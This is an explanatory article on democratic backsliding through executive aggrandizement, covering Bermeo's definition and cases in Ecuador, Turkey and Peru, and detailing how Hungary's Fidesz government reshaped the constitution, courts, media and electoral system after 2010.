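# Democratic backsliding through executive aggrandizement: how elected leaders dismantle checks by legal steps, and how it is reversed

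## What is executive aggrandizement?

In 2007 Rafael Correa, the new president of Ecuador, held a referendum on whether the country should elect an assembly to write a new constitution. Eighty-two percent of voters said yes. Correa then persuaded the newly elected assembly to send Congress into permanent recess and make the laws itself. Each step followed a vote, and together they removed the Congress that could have opposed him.

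Executive aggrandizement is the political scientist Nancy Bermeo's term, in *On Democratic Backsliding* (2016), for when an elected executive (a president or prime minister and their government) weakens the checks on its power one at a time, through legal changes that leave opponents less able to challenge it. A check is any institution that can block, review, expose or remove the executive, such as a court, a parliament, an auditor, a free press or a fair election. Executive aggrandizement is one form of democratic backsliding, which Bermeo defines as the state-led weakening or removal of the political institutions that sustain an existing democracy. Scholars most often apply the term to Hungary under Viktor Orbán, Venezuela under Hugo Chávez, Turkey under Recep Tayyip Erdoğan and El Salvador under Nayib Bukele. Whether it fits the United States under Donald Trump is disputed.

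The definition has four parts. The leader wins a free election and stays in office throughout, so there is no ouster to resist. The leader weakens checks on executive power in steps, often over years. These changes go through legal channels, such as a referendum, a constituent assembly, or the existing parliament and courts once the leader's supporters hold a majority in them. The leader can also claim a mandate for the changes, and Bermeo treats this mandate as the defining feature. Because people vote on the changes or a freely elected official decrees them by law, the government can present them as the people's will.

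Ecuador shows how the steps connect. In 2008, 64 percent of voters approved a new constitution, which a two-thirds majority of the legislature could amend. The government then changed the rules for licensing parties, drawing districts and allocating seats. In 2013 President Correa's party won 73 percent of the seats, enough to amend the constitution, while its strongest rival won less than 9 percent. In December 2015 the legislature voted to abolish presidential term limits. Correa had a strong mandate, averaging almost 56 percent of the vote across three elections, but few of those voters were probably thinking about how seats were allocated.

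### How it differs from coups and fraud

In a military coup, officers or other state elites illegally oust a sitting executive. During the Cold War they usually took power with no end date. In what Bermeo calls a promissory coup, they claim to be defending democracy and promise elections soon. In an autogolpe, or self-coup, an elected leader suspends the constitution outright to take power in one sweep, as Alberto Fujimori did in Peru in 1992. Unlike executive aggrandizement, all of these are sudden and openly break the rules.

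Executive aggrandizement most closely resembles strategic electoral manipulation, in which the government gives itself an unfair advantage long before polling day. The government may severely restrict opponents' access to the media, spend public money on its own campaign, keep rivals off the ballot or fill the electoral commission with its own people, while making sure the election itself does not look fraudulent. The two often occur together, and a law that packs an electoral commission is an example of both. Manipulation targets the next election, while aggrandizement also removes the bodies that restrain a government between elections.

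Bermeo found that open-ended coups, autogolpes and blatant election-day fraud became rarer after the Cold War, while promissory coups, aggrandizement and strategic manipulation persisted or increased. Her evidence is firmer for some of these trends than for others. Five elected leaders carried out autogolpes in the 1990s (in Peru, Armenia, Belarus, Zambia and Haiti), but Niger was the only democracy to have one between 2000 and 2013. Promissory coups rose from 35 percent of successful coups before 1990 to 85 percent afterwards, but the total number of successful coups fell, and she counts only twelve successful promissory coups in democracies between 1990 and 2012. Her evidence on manipulation comes from monitored elections, where harassment of opponents and disqualification of their leaders increased between 1991 and 2010. She has no count of aggrandizement, so the claim that it is spreading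 rests on her cases, which include Turkey, Ecuador, Senegal, Ukraine, Sri Lanka and Mozambique.

Her data also end in the mid-2010s. *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026), the yearly survey of the V-Dem (Varieties of Democracy) project in Gothenburg, reports a resurgence of military coups in the Sahel and lists a self-coup in Tunisia in 2022. So the sudden forms still occur, and their decline may turn out to be temporary.

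### The checks, and the regimes they sustain

Most accounts of aggrandizement turn on the same handful of institutions.

- A constitutional court can strike down a law or decree that conflicts with the constitution, even one that parliament passed by a wide margin.
- The ordinary courts can convict a minister of corruption, annul an unlawful order and throw out a baseless case against an opponent.
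- A parliament can reject the executive's bills and budget, investigate its conduct and, in many countries, remove it.
- An electoral authority can put opposition candidates on the ballot and certify a result that the government has lost.
- Public media can give the opposition airtime and carry bad news about the government to people who follow no other source.
- Private media can investigate the government and publish what they find, provided their owners do not depend on state contracts.
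- Civil society, which covers associations, unions and watchdog groups, can collect evidence, bring lawsuits and fill the streets.

In *Backsliding*, a study of sixteen countries, Haggard and Kaufman also count ombudsmen, whistleblower laws, central banks and anti-corruption agencies as checks on executive power. They include civil servants who follow the law rather than the leader's wishes.

Political scientists sort these limits by who imposes them. Horizontal constraints come from other state bodies, such as courts, parliaments and auditors. Vertical constraints come from voters, who can replace the government at an election. Some institutions serve both. The electoral authority is a state body whose job is to make votes count, and journalists inform both judges and voters. Haggard and Kaufman find that leaders typically weaken horizontal constraints first, because captured courts and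 a compliant civil service make it easier to restrict speech, assembly and finally the vote. They emphasize parliament because an executive can do a good deal of damage alone but needs legislators to rewrite the laws on judges, media or elections. In their view, control of the legislature appears necessary for concentrating power, though not sufficient.

V-Dem's four regime types follow roughly the same division. The project classifies countries based on the judgments of country experts. Nord and colleagues give these totals for the end of 2025.

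| Regime type | What defines it | Countries | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liberal democracy | Free and fair elections, plus courts and a legislature that constrain the executive, civil liberties and equality before the law | 31 | Denmark, Chile |
| Electoral democracy | Free and fair multiparty elections, with adequate suffrage and freedom of expression and association | 56 | Poland, Ecuador |
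| Electoral autocracy | Multiparty elections without enough of those freedoms, or without enough fairness | 57 | Turkey, El Salvador |
| Closed autocracy | No multiparty elections for the executive | 35 | China, Saudi Arabia |

A leader who disables the courts and parliament of a liberal democracy turns it into an electoral democracy, in which people still vote freely. The country becomes an autocracy only if the damage also reaches the press, the opposition and the elections, and many countries never get that far. Haggard and Kaufman call the decline erosion when democracy survives in a weakened form and reversion when it ends in authoritarian rule. V-Dem places 21 countries so close to the line between democracy and autocracy that measurement error could put them on either side.

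### Hard cases

Some of the institutions that elected leaders attack did not deserve protection. Many of Erdoğan's measures in Turkey targeted military and civilian elites whose own democratic record was poor, and Bermeo grants that they had what even critics called "a democratizing edge". Correa also had grounds to see the institutions he attacked as a threat to elected government, because each of his three elected predecessors had lost office early under pressure from the press, street protest, legislators and judges. Bermeo concludes that leaders can sometimes cause backsliding while intending to deepen democracy.

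Other scholars make purpose part of the definition. Haggard and Kaufman define backsliding as the purposeful effort of autocrats, and Waldner and Lust (2018), in *Unwelcome Change*, look for clearly intended efforts. On a strict reading of either, a sincere reformer who ends up with no checks left would not count. Bermeo's version is easier to use because one can observe where power went, while a nefarious purpose, as she points out, is often difficult to prove. If a government ends an army's veto over politics and hands the decision to parliament or to judges it does not choose, democracy gains. If the decision goes to the president's office, an unelected check has been removed without being replaced. After Turkey's 2010 referendum on the courts, which was part of a campaign against the old elites, the president named fourteen of the seventeen Constitutional Court judges.

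A single package of measures can expand some rights and restrict others, sometimes by design. In its summary of a panel on backsliding, the research organisation NORC lists "camouflage" among the signs seen in Chávez's Venezuela, meaning policies that expanded rights for some groups while undermining them for the opposition. Governments can also restrict rights to defend democracy, as Czechoslovakia and Finland did against extremist parties between the world wars. Haggard and Kaufman accept that this justification can be genuine, but they judged it disingenuous in most of the cases they studied where it was used.

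The most common dispute is over whether a routine-looking law counts as executive aggrandizement. Suppose a government with 55 percent of the seats lowers the retirement age of constitutional judges from 70 to 65 and explains that the bench needs renewal. A retirement age of 65 is not undemocratic in itself. Bermeo notes that established democracies regularly amend their laws on elections, communications and associations. They also amend their laws on courts. The size of the majority doesn't settle the question, since most parliamentary governments command one. Precedent doesn't settle it either. Viktor Yanukovych, Ukraine's president until 2014, engineered a return to the country's 1996 constitution, which had been in force for years, and thereby gained the power to hire and fire the prime minister, cabinet members and governors on his own.

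The effect of a new retirement age for judges depends on details that the headline leaves out. If the new age applies only to future appointees, and an independent council selects them, the government gains almost nothing. If it forces a third of the judges to retire within a year and the prime minister fills the vacancies, the government has packed the court by choosing the people who will review its laws.

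Even then, a careful scholar might wait before calling this backsliding. Waldner and Lust warn that not every dispute over district boundaries, voter registration or executive privilege qualifies, and they require a decline in at least two of three dimensions: competition, participation and accountability. Our court-packing law damages only accountability, so it would take a further step, such as a media law that handicaps the opposition, to meet the rule. The rule guards well against false alarms in research, where coding a case a few years late does little harm. It is much less useful to a legislator who has to vote on the retirement bill, because by the time competition suffers too, the government will already have packed the court that could have stopped the second law.

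Jee, Lueders and Myrick (2022), in *Towards a unified approach to research on democratic backsliding*, reviewed more than a hundred articles and papers and traced much of the disagreement about backsliding to inconsistent definitions of democracy. Someone who defines democracy as free elections alone would see no damage from packing a court until the judges rule on an election, while someone who also requires limits on the winner's power would see damage immediately.

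In Peru, the aggressor has been the legislature instead of the executive. President Pedro Castillo, elected in 2021, attempted a self-coup in December 2022. It failed, and Congress removed him the same day. According to Review of Democracy's *Autocratization without Spectacle* (2026), a coalition of parties then governed from Congress. It installed allies in the executive, shielded its own members, expanded its power over other institutions and co-opted the bodies meant to oversee it. Congress removed Castillo's successor, Dina Boluarte, in October 2025, and her successor, José Jerí, in February 2026. Sosa-Villagarcia, Incio and Arce call this pattern legislative authoritarianism and argue in *The Rise of Legislative Authoritarianism* that even fragmented groups of legislators can concentrate power.

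*Democratic Entropy and Transactional Rule* (Review of Democracy, 2025) argues instead that nobody is consolidating power. People ignore the existing rules, so deals decide outcomes and power fragments. An earlier essay, *why we must go beyond the backsliding paradigm* (UCL Europe Blog, 2021), cautioned against viewing every troubled democracy only in terms of backsliding. The co-opted oversight bodies seem to me the best evidence against the entropy view, since someone had to capture them and someone now benefits. But the absence of any lasting leader or programme is hard to reconcile with consolidation, and V-Dem still classed Peru as an electoral democracy at the end of 2025.

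Peru has suffered backsliding in Bermeo's sense, because state actors weakened institutions that sustain its democracy. It has not suffered executive aggrandizement, because its presidents became easier to remove. Reforms that strengthen parliament against the president are therefore not inherently safer for democracy than reforms that do the reverse.

### What marks a reform as aggrandizement

A reform can be legal, win a popular vote and have good stated intentions and still be executive aggrandizement, so these features are not evidence against it. Better evidence is what the executive can do after the reform that it could not do before.

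- Can the affected body still rule, report or vote against the executive, and who now picks its members?
- Does the change remove people already in post, or does it apply only to their successors?
- Have other checks weakened in the same direction within a few years?
- Has it become harder for the opposition to win the next election?

A bad answer about who picks the members is a reason for alarm, though one reform rarely proves executive aggrandizement. Several bad answers come close to proving it if the executive gains each time.

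Correa's media and association rules show why it helps to ask this about each clause separately, since a defensible clause does not justify the rest of the package. One provision barred banks and their shareholders from owning media outlets, an ordinary rule against conflicts of interest that may even have made the press freer. Another made journalists legally liable for information not deemed "true, verified, opportune [and] contextualized", a standard vague enough to cover almost any critical report. A third let the state dissolve a citizens' organisation that it judged to have strayed from its original purpose.

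## How did Fidesz take control of Hungary's constitution and courts?

In April 2010 Fidesz, a right-wing party led by Viktor Orbán, won Hungary's parliamentary election together with its small Christian Democratic ally. The two parties took 52.7 percent of the vote but 68 percent of the seats (262 of 386), because almost half the seats went to the winners of individual districts. Hungary has no upper house, and two-thirds of the members of parliament could amend the constitution. The coalition therefore had a supermajority, enough seats to change the constitution alone, with four to spare. Orbán did not need a referendum or a constituent assembly, both of which Correa had needed to get around Ecuador's Congress.

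In *Request for the opening of a monitoring procedure in respect of Hungary*, Lundgren and Fischerová (2013) reported on how the coalition used those seats. They wrote for the Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation separate from the European Union. By the end of 2012, parliament had passed 589 laws and amendments, as many in half a term as the previous parliament had passed in four years. Coalition members introduced many of the most important ones as private bills. Ministries had to publish their drafts for public consultation, but individual members did not, so a private bill could become law within weeks. Parliament adopted only one of the 354 bills that opposition members introduced.

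### Amending the old constitution

Between May 2010 and the end of 2011 the coalition amended the existing constitution twelve times. On 5 July 2010 it changed how parliament nominates judges to the Constitutional Court. Until then every party in parliament had equal weight on the nominating committee, so a candidate needed support well beyond the government. Seats on the court sometimes stayed empty because the parties could not agree. The amendment made each party's weight on the committee match its share of seats in parliament. The coalition could now both nominate judges and elect them with its two-thirds majority.

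The July amendment also repealed a safeguard that required four-fifths of the members to approve the procedure for drafting a new constitution. The coalition was 47 votes short of four-fifths, but repealing the rule took only a two-thirds majority, which it had.

The fight over the Constitutional Court's powers began in 2010, when parliament imposed a retroactive 98 percent tax on the severance pay of dismissed public officials. The court annulled the tax on 28 October. In November the coalition amended the constitution so that the court could no longer review laws on the budget, taxes or customs duties, except for violations of the rights to life and human dignity, freedom of thought and religion, data protection, and citizenship. Parliament then passed the severance tax again. In May 2011 the court annulled it a second time, now as a violation of human dignity, one of the remaining exceptions.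 But the court could no longer strike down a tax for violating the right to property.

In June 2011 the coalition enlarged the court from 11 judges to 15. This was court-packing because the government controlled who filled the new seats. The size alone is weak evidence, since the court had 15 seats from its founding in 1989 until parliament cut them to 11 in 1994. The Fundamental Law, the new constitution that parliament had adopted in April, already provided for 15 judges from January 2012, but the June amendment brought the date forward to September 2011. On 27 June parliament elected five judges, four to the new seats and one to a vacancy. One of the five was a sitting Fidesz member and one of the amendment's proponents.

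Parliament also began choosing the court's president, whom the judges had elected from among themselves, and replaced the judges' renewable nine-year terms with single twelve-year terms. Lundgren and Fischerová think the ban on re-election made the judges more independent. The longer terms also meant that the coalition's choices would serve through three parliaments.

The coalition had elected only five of the court's fifteen judges, and for the next year and a half the court went on ruling against the government, usually by ten votes to five. The dissenters were very often those five judges. Lundgren and Fischerová heard no complaints about the court's independence during their visits, but they did hear that the coalition's appointees would hold a majority, eight of the fifteen seats, by March 2013.

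### A new constitution without a referendum

A parliamentary committee with opposition members had started work on a new constitution in June 2010. The opposition parties walked out that autumn, some in protest at the cut in the court's powers. Members of the coalition meanwhile wrote their own draft in private and submitted it to parliament on 14 March 2011. Parliament adopted it as the Fundamental Law on 18 April, in a vote that the opposition boycotted, and it took effect on 1 January 2012.

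The opposition had called for a referendum. Fidesz replied that its two-thirds majority was already a mandate, and the authorities instead sent a questionnaire to about 8 million voters. Its twelve questions covered topics such as public debt, life imprisonment and whether parents should vote on behalf of their children, but none asked about the draft constitution. Around 900,000 people replied, and nobody published the results.

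Under the Fundamental Law, the Constitutional Court still could not fully review budget and tax laws while state debt exceeded half of gross domestic product, and debt then stood at about 80 percent. The coalition also limited who could bring a case. Since the transition from communism, anyone had been able to ask the court to review any law, and about 1,600 people a year did so. Ending this right was defensible, since the Venice Commission, the Council of Europe's panel of constitutional lawyers, considered it exceptional in Europe and thought it risked overwhelming the court. People directly affected by a law could still complain to the court.

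However, only the government, the ombudsman or a quarter of the members of parliament could now challenge a law without a specific legal dispute. The Socialists and the small liberal-left party LMP had 75 members between them and needed 97, so they could not file a challenge without the far-right Jobbik party. The ombudsman, whom an earlier parliament had elected with cross-party support, filed most of the challenges. He sent the court more than 25 requests before his term ended in September 2013.

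### The ordinary courts

Hungary's change to the retirement age of judges was harsher than the hypothetical bill discussed above. Judges had been able to serve until 70, but the coalition wrote into the Fundamental Law that they must retire at the general retirement age, then 62. Those already past 62 had to leave by 30 June 2012, and those who reached it during 2012 had to leave by the end of that year. The rule covered 274 judges, a tenth of the judiciary. Of the first 228 to leave, 121 administered courts or supervised other judges. At the time, the government was planning to raise the general retirement age to 65.

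In April 2011, Hungary's senior judges argued in a joint statement that a retirement age for judges was being put in the new constitution, the Fundamental Law, so that nobody could contest it before the Constitutional Court. The European Court of Human Rights' *Case of Baka v. Hungary* (2016) reproduces the statement.

The coalition also changed who would choose the replacements. Until 2012 the National Council of Justice, under the president of the Supreme Court, had managed the courts. Most of its powers then passed to one person, the president of a new National Judicial Office, whom parliament elects by a two-thirds vote for a nine-year term. The office's president could appoint judges, appoint and dismiss court presidents, move judges to other courts and transfer individual cases from one court to another. The law set no clear criteria for these decisions, and nobody could appeal against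 them. In July 2012, under pressure from the Council of Europe, parliament required the president to get the agreement of a council of judges before departing from the ranking of candidates, and gave applicants a right of appeal. The president could still cancel a competition after the candidates had been ranked.

András Baka, the president of the Supreme Court, lost his post in the same reform. Parliament had elected him in June 2009 for six years. As head of the National Council of Justice, he also had a legal duty to comment on bills that affected the courts. He told Orbán that the retirement rule was humiliating, and he told parliament that the new office's powers had no precedent in Europe. In August 2011 he became the first Supreme Court president to challenge a law before the Constitutional Court, which ruled in his favor that December.

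Government politicians had repeatedly promised that Baka, the chief justice, would stay. In April 2011 Gergely Gulyás, a Fidesz member of parliament, said on the radio that only the court's name would change. In July the government assured the Venice Commission that it would not use transitional rules to end anyone's term unduly, and in October the state secretary of justice said on television that the law would give no ground for replacing the chief justice. On 3 November Baka spoke against the reform in parliament. Between 19 and 23 November coalition members, starting with Gulyás, tabled amendments to end his term. Baka lost the court's presidency on 1 January 2012, three and a half years early.

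The coalition used a change in the Supreme Court's name to remove its president, Baka. When the court took its historical title, the Kúria, the presidency had to be filled again. Baka and his vice-president lost their offices, while the other judges kept their seats. A new rule required candidates for the presidency to have served five years as a judge in Hungary. Baka could not stand because his seventeen years as a judge at the European Court of Human Rights did not count. On 13 December 2011 parliament elected Péter Darák to lead the Kúria and put Tünde Handó in charge of the National Judicial Office.

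### Why winning in court did not restore the posts

The retired judges won first in Hungary, where the Constitutional Court split seven to seven on 16 July 2012 and the court's president used his casting vote to annul the retirement rule. The majority accepted that parliament could lower the retirement age, but found that removing judges within three months broke the principle that a government may not remove judges at will. But Hungary's president had signed the orders retiring the judges nine days earlier. He did not withdraw them, and they stayed in force even though their legal basis was gone.

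So the judges had to sue individually in the labour courts. Several won, and Handó appealed because she disagreed with the reasoning. Even a judge who won a final judgment would have had to go through a new appointment procedure and could have ended up at a different court.

The European Commission had also sued Hungary, and it won on 6 November 2012. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *The radical lowering of the retirement age for Hungarian judges* (2012) explains the ruling. Hungary said it wanted a uniform retirement age across public-sector professions and a better balance of ages on the bench. The court accepted both aims as legitimate but found that the law served neither. It was inconsistent with uniformity because it abruptly cut the retirement age for judges by eight years while the government planned to raise the age for everyone else by three. It would not have balanced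 the ages either, because eight age groups would leave in 2012 and only one in 2013, leaving young lawyers few openings for years afterwards.

The Commission had sued under an EU directive on equal treatment at work, so the EU court ruled on age discrimination and did not consider whether the government had interfered with the judiciary. A government can remedy age discrimination with a longer transition and compensation. Hungary's new law, in force from April 2013, lowered the retirement age to 65 over ten years and gave the retired judges thirty days to choose among three options.

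| Option | What the judge received | What the judge gave up |
|---|---|---|
| Return to the bench | Back pay for the months of forced retirement | Any senior post that someone else now held |
| Go on stand-by | A top-up of the pension to 80 percent of basic salary | Regular work, apart from occasional assignments |
| Leave | One year's salary | The job |

Senior posts mattered most for control of the courts, and a returning court president could have the old post back only if it was still empty. The European Commission (2013) closed its case that November because Hungary had changed its law.

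Baka's case took longer. His former vice-president challenged the loss of his own office in the Constitutional Court, which ruled against him by eight votes to seven in March 2013. The majority held that the Kúria had new tasks and might need different people to carry them out. The dissenters said the vice-president's job had hardly changed. The coalition was due to have elected eight of the judges by that month, but the vote totals do not show whether those eight formed the majority.

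A chamber of the European Court of Human Rights ruled unanimously for Baka in May 2014, when he had thirteen months of his term left. The government asked for a rehearing before the Grand Chamber, which on 23 June 2016 again found that Hungary had violated his right to have a court hear his case and his freedom of expression, and awarded him damages. By then his term had expired, on 22 June 2015, and Darák had held the post since 2012.

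### Overruling the court by amendment

Until 2013 the Constitutional Court could still annul most ordinary laws, and the coalition got around it by writing rules the court had annulled into the constitution. On 30 December 2011 parliament adopted Transitional Provisions for the Fundamental Law, though many of them were permanent. One let the prosecutor general choose which court would hear a case, a power the Constitutional Court had annulled eleven days earlier in the case Baka brought.

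On 28 December 2012 the court annulled most of the Transitional Provisions because rules that add to the constitution must be in its text. Coalition members responded by proposing the Fourth Amendment on 8 February 2013, and parliament adopted it on 11 March. The amendment moved most of the annulled provisions into the constitution and gave constitutional backing to other measures the court had rejected, such as penalties for sleeping rough and a narrow definition of the family.

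Parliament used the same amendment to change the court's own position in three ways:

- The court can review constitutional amendments only for errors of procedure, such as a faulty vote, and cannot rule on their content.
- Its decisions from before 2012 no longer have force, which stripped it of two decades of precedent.
- Budget and tax laws passed while state debt is high stay exempt from full review even after the debt falls.

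The government defended the amendment as mostly technical. Its *Background Document on the Fourth Amendment to the Fundamental Law* points out that the court had objected to the form of the Transitional Provisions and that parliament corrected that form. It counts only 5 percent of the text as new. It also argues that limiting the court's review of amendments took nothing from the court, which had itself refused at least fifteen times to judge their content. The rulings it quotes support this argument. In 1994, for example, the court held that a provision adopted by a two-thirds majority becomes part of the constitution and so cannot be unconstitutional.

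That precedent was much less dangerous when governments rarely held two-thirds of the seats. A coalition that can amend the constitution alone can write any law the court annuls into the constitution, leaving the court nothing to rule on. The government did not do so every time. Fidesz dropped compulsory voter registration after the court struck it down in January 2013, and the final text of the amendment left out the prosecutor general's power to choose courts.

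Officials also stressed that several clauses only allowed future laws and did not require them, so a mild law could soften a harsh clause. The Venice Commission's *Opinion on the Fourth Amendment to the Fundamental Law of Hungary* (2013) replies that a clause has to be judged by what it permits. The Commission revised its draft after hearing the government, which announced in the Hungarian Government's *The Venice Commission modified its draft opinion* that several criticisms had been removed. The final opinion still found that parliament was systematically answering the court's decisions with constitutional amendments, and that the result was "the abolition of the essential difference between constitution-making and ordinary politics".

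### The mandate, and how long it lasts

The broader defence was that Hungary needed a new constitution and that the voters had authorised Fidesz to write it. The first half of that argument is strong. The communists adopted the old constitution in 1949. Jakab and Sonnevend (2013), in *Continuity with Deficiencies*, explain that the communist party and the democratic opposition rewrote its substance in 1989 and meant the result to be provisional. By 2010 no government had replaced it, including a Socialist and liberal coalition that held two-thirds of the seats from 1994 to 1998. But by then little about it was still communist except its date, and its communist origin does not explain why the replacement should have weakened the Constitutional Court, which Hungary created in 1989.

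The second half of the argument is weaker. Fidesz won a free election with a clear majority of the votes, so it had a mandate to govern and to propose a constitution. Lundgren and Fischerová object that the two-thirds requirement exists so that several parties have to agree on a constitution. The requirement no longer protects anyone when one coalition has enough votes on its own, and they argue that Fidesz's coalition still had a duty to seek agreement.

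More seriously, the coalition also bound future governments. Scholars call this entrenchment, which means adopting rules or appointing loyal officials that a later ordinary majority cannot change or remove. In Hungary it rested partly on cardinal laws, which parliament can pass or change only with the votes of two-thirds of the members present. The Fundamental Law requires them for about 26 subjects. Officials replied that cardinal laws had existed since 1989 and that the number had fallen, and Lundgren and Fischerová agree that the old constitution already had too many. But the coalition extended the requirement to matters on which parties normally compete, including family policy, general taxation and pensions. It also put the boundaries of electoral districts into a cardinal law. Halmai (2012) wrote in *Towards an illiberal democracy* that the government could now set its economic and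 social policy in stone.

Long appointments worked alongside the cardinal laws. Parliament sits for four years, and these officials serve two or three times as long.

| Office | Term | Who chooses |
|---|---|---|
| Constitutional Court judge | 12 years (previously 9, renewable) | Two-thirds of parliament |
| President of the State Audit Office | 12 years | Two-thirds of parliament |
| President of the Kúria | 9 years (previously 6) | Two-thirds of parliament |
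| President of the National Judicial Office | 9 years | Two-thirds of parliament |
| Prosecutor general | 9 years | Two-thirds of parliament (previously a simple majority) |
| President of the data protection authority | 9 years | President of the republic |

The heads of the new media regulator also received nine-year terms. The coalition had enough seats to fill every post alone, so the two-thirds vote did not have its usual benefit of making the government find judges and prosecutors the opposition could accept. A later government without two-thirds could not replace the holders until their terms ended. Even then, if parliament could not agree on a new president of the National Judicial Office, the vice-president, whom the outgoing president had appointed, would take over.

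Bánkuti, Halmai and Scheppele (2012), in *Hungary's Illiberal Turn*, recognized early that the government had given itself the widest possible freedom to act, while its loyalists in long-term posts could veto what later governments wanted to do. The clearest example is the Budget Council, which must approve the state budget before parliament can adopt it. Its members are the president of the National Bank, the head of the State Audit Office and the council's own president, all with terms of six years or more. In March 2013 the former economy minister, a Fidesz member of parliament, became president of the bank. A party that won 55 percent of the seats at the next election could have formed a government, but it would have needed opposition votes to change the pension system and the council's consent to pass a budget.

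## How did Fidesz tilt Hungary's media and elections?

The long appointments and cardinal laws would have protected Fidesz's decisions after an election defeat, but the party stayed in power for sixteen years. Fidesz and its Christian Democratic ally won again in 2014, 2018 and 2022, each time with a supermajority. Voters could choose among many parties, and international observers found the polling well organised. By then, though, the coalition had changed the news voters received and how their votes became seats.

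### Capturing the media

The coalition started with the regulator. The 2010 Media Act set rules for broadcasters and the press, and a new Media Council enforced them. According to Scheppele (2022), in *How Viktor Orbán Wins*, Fidesz controlled the council, which could impose fines large enough to bankrupt an outlet. The law required balanced coverage but did not make clear what that meant. *Hungary, Parliamentary Elections, 6 April 2014* (2014), a report by election observers from ODIHR, the elections and human-rights office of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), concluded that the unclear rules and the council's lack of political balance left media outlets uncertain. This uncertainty gave editors a reason to soften any story that might bring a fine.

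Fidesz probably tilted the media more through advertising money and ownership than through fines. In Scheppele's account, the government withdrew state advertising from critical outlets in 2010 and threatened to cut off private firms that kept advertising in them. News organisations everywhere were losing income to the internet, so foreigners could easily mistake the damage for ordinary decline. Once the outlets were weak, businessmen close to Orbán bought many of them cheaply, and the state began advertising in them again.

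ODIHR's *Hungary, Parliamentary Elections and Referendum, 3 April 2022* (2022) cites figures from Kantar, an advertising research agency, on advertising by the government and companies affiliated with it. In 2020 they bought advertising worth 34.2 billion forints (about €86 million) on TV2, a channel that favoured Fidesz, and 4.05 billion forints' worth on its rival RTL Klub, which had more viewers. The gap in 2021 was almost the same. Kantar used list prices, so the sums actually paid may have been lower. The government told ODIHR that an agency chose outlets to suit each campaign's target audience, but it published no breakdown. Its explanation does not easily account for the more popular channel getting about an eighth as much.

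Fidesz's reliance on friendly businessmen was risky because they could change sides. Lajos Simicska, one of Orbán's most loyal oligarchs, broke with him after the 2014 election and turned his outlets against the government before the 2018 vote, though he later gave up his companies to Orbán loyalists. After the 2018 election, pro-government owners donated their outlets to a new body, the Central European Press and Media Foundation (KESMA). ODIHR counts 476 outlets in the transfer, including the main regional newspapers, while Scheppele puts the number above five hundred.

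The competition authority and the media regulator had blocked media mergers in 2011 and 2017, but a government decree exempted KESMA from review by either body on the grounds of its "national strategic importance". The Constitutional Court accepted that merging media companies does not necessarily harm press diversity.

Hungary's public broadcaster, Duna Média, runs seven television channels, seven radio stations and the country's only news agency. A separate state-funded body, MTVA, makes its programmes and received about 130 billion forints (€340 million) for 2022. Former and current MTVA journalists told ODIHR about an established system of censorship in which outsiders approved editorial content. The media regulator replied that public media in Hungary traditionally support the government.

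Television coverage was biased in tone, which airtime figures do not capture. In the month before the 2022 election, the public channel M1 devoted 50 percent of its political news to the government, 5 percent to Fidesz and 43 percent to the opposition alliance. But its coverage of the government and Fidesz was mainly positive, and it rarely distinguished between the two. In 2014, on three of the five television stations that ODIHR monitored, nearly all coverage of Fidesz's campaign was positive and more than half the coverage of the main opposition alliance was negative. The regulator measured only the amount of coverage, and it published its figures for February and March 2022 in June, two months after the vote.

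### The electoral law of 2011

Parliament passed a new electoral law on 23 December 2011, and it first applied in 2014.

| | Old system (1990 to 2010) | New system (from 2014) |
|---|---|---|
| Seats in parliament | 386 | 199 |
| Seats for individual constituencies | 176 (46 percent) | 106 (53 percent) |
| Rounds of voting in a constituency | Two | One |
| Other seats | 152 from regional party lists, 58 as compensation | 93 from national party lists |
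| Constituency votes that count again for party lists | Votes for losing candidates | Votes for losing candidates and the winner's surplus |
| Citizens without a home in Hungary | No vote | A vote for a party list |

Much of the change to the electoral system was defensible. Many Hungarians thought the old parliament was too big, and the Constitutional Court had ruled in 2005 and 2010 that the old constituencies were too unequal. The Venice Commission and ODIHR's *Joint Opinion on the Act on the Elections of Members of Parliament* (2012) called the smaller parliament, the single round and voting from abroad neutral by international standards, since each country may choose its own electoral system. But it criticised the lack of consultation, since the coalition had again relied on bills proposed by individual members of parliament.

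The single round mattered because the opposition was split between the left, LMP and Jobbik. In a two-round contest, parties can run separately first and then unite behind the strongest challenger. With one round, they must agree on a joint candidate beforehand or risk losing to a party that most voters did not choose.

### Districts

Because parliament was now smaller, every constituency had to be redrawn. The government drew the map in private, and parliament wrote the boundaries into a cardinal law. Scheppele reports that districts ranged from about 60,000 to about 90,000 voters and that the large ones were in left-wing strongholds, so each vote there counted for less. The Hungarian research institute Political Capital calculated that if Fidesz and the left won equal numbers of votes on this map, Fidesz would get ten more seats. It also found that the new map would have given Fidesz a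 win in the 2006 election, which the party lost.

The new districts were at first less unequal in size than the old ones, but the boundaries hardly changed as people moved. By 2022, 25 of the 106 constituencies were more than 10 percent from the average size, and the largest deviation was 33 percent. The law required parliament to redraw any district that deviated by more than 20 percent. In August 2020 the National Election Office sent the justice ministry new boundaries for the districts over that limit, but the government never put them to parliament. An opposition member introduced the same proposal that December, and parliament voted it down.

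### Compensation for the winner

Many countries that combine constituencies with party lists give parties some compensation for votes cast for their defeated candidates. Hungary's new law also compensates the winner's party. Suppose candidate A receives 40,000 votes in a constituency, B 25,000 and C 10,000. Under the old rule, B's 25,000 votes and C's 10,000 counted again for their parties in the proportional contest. A's party gained nothing further because it had already won the seat.

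The new law keeps those transfers and adds one for A's party. To beat B, A needed only 25,001 votes, one more than B received. The law treats the rest as surplus and adds them to the votes for A's party list:

40,000 − 25,001 = 14,999

Scheppele estimates that a list seat typically requires about 60,000 votes, so four constituencies like this one would give A's party roughly one extra seat.

The surplus grows with A's lead over the runner-up, so it grows when the opposition splits. If B and C had united behind one candidate and kept all their voters, that candidate would have received 35,000 votes. A would still have won, but with a surplus of only 4,999. A divided opposition therefore loses constituencies it might have won and increases the winner's bonus in those it would have lost anyway.

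### Small parties and joint lists

Election law made it hard for opposition parties to cooperate without merging. A party could run a national list only if it nominated candidates in at least 27 constituencies, spread over nine counties and Budapest. Three parties could in principle have divided the 106 constituencies among themselves and still kept separate lists. In 2020 parliament raised the minimum to 71 constituencies, so any two parties with their own lists had to run against each other in at least 36. Parties could instead run a joint list, but it needed 10 percent of the vote to enter parliament if two parties shared it and 15 percent if three or more did, compared with 5 percent for a single party.

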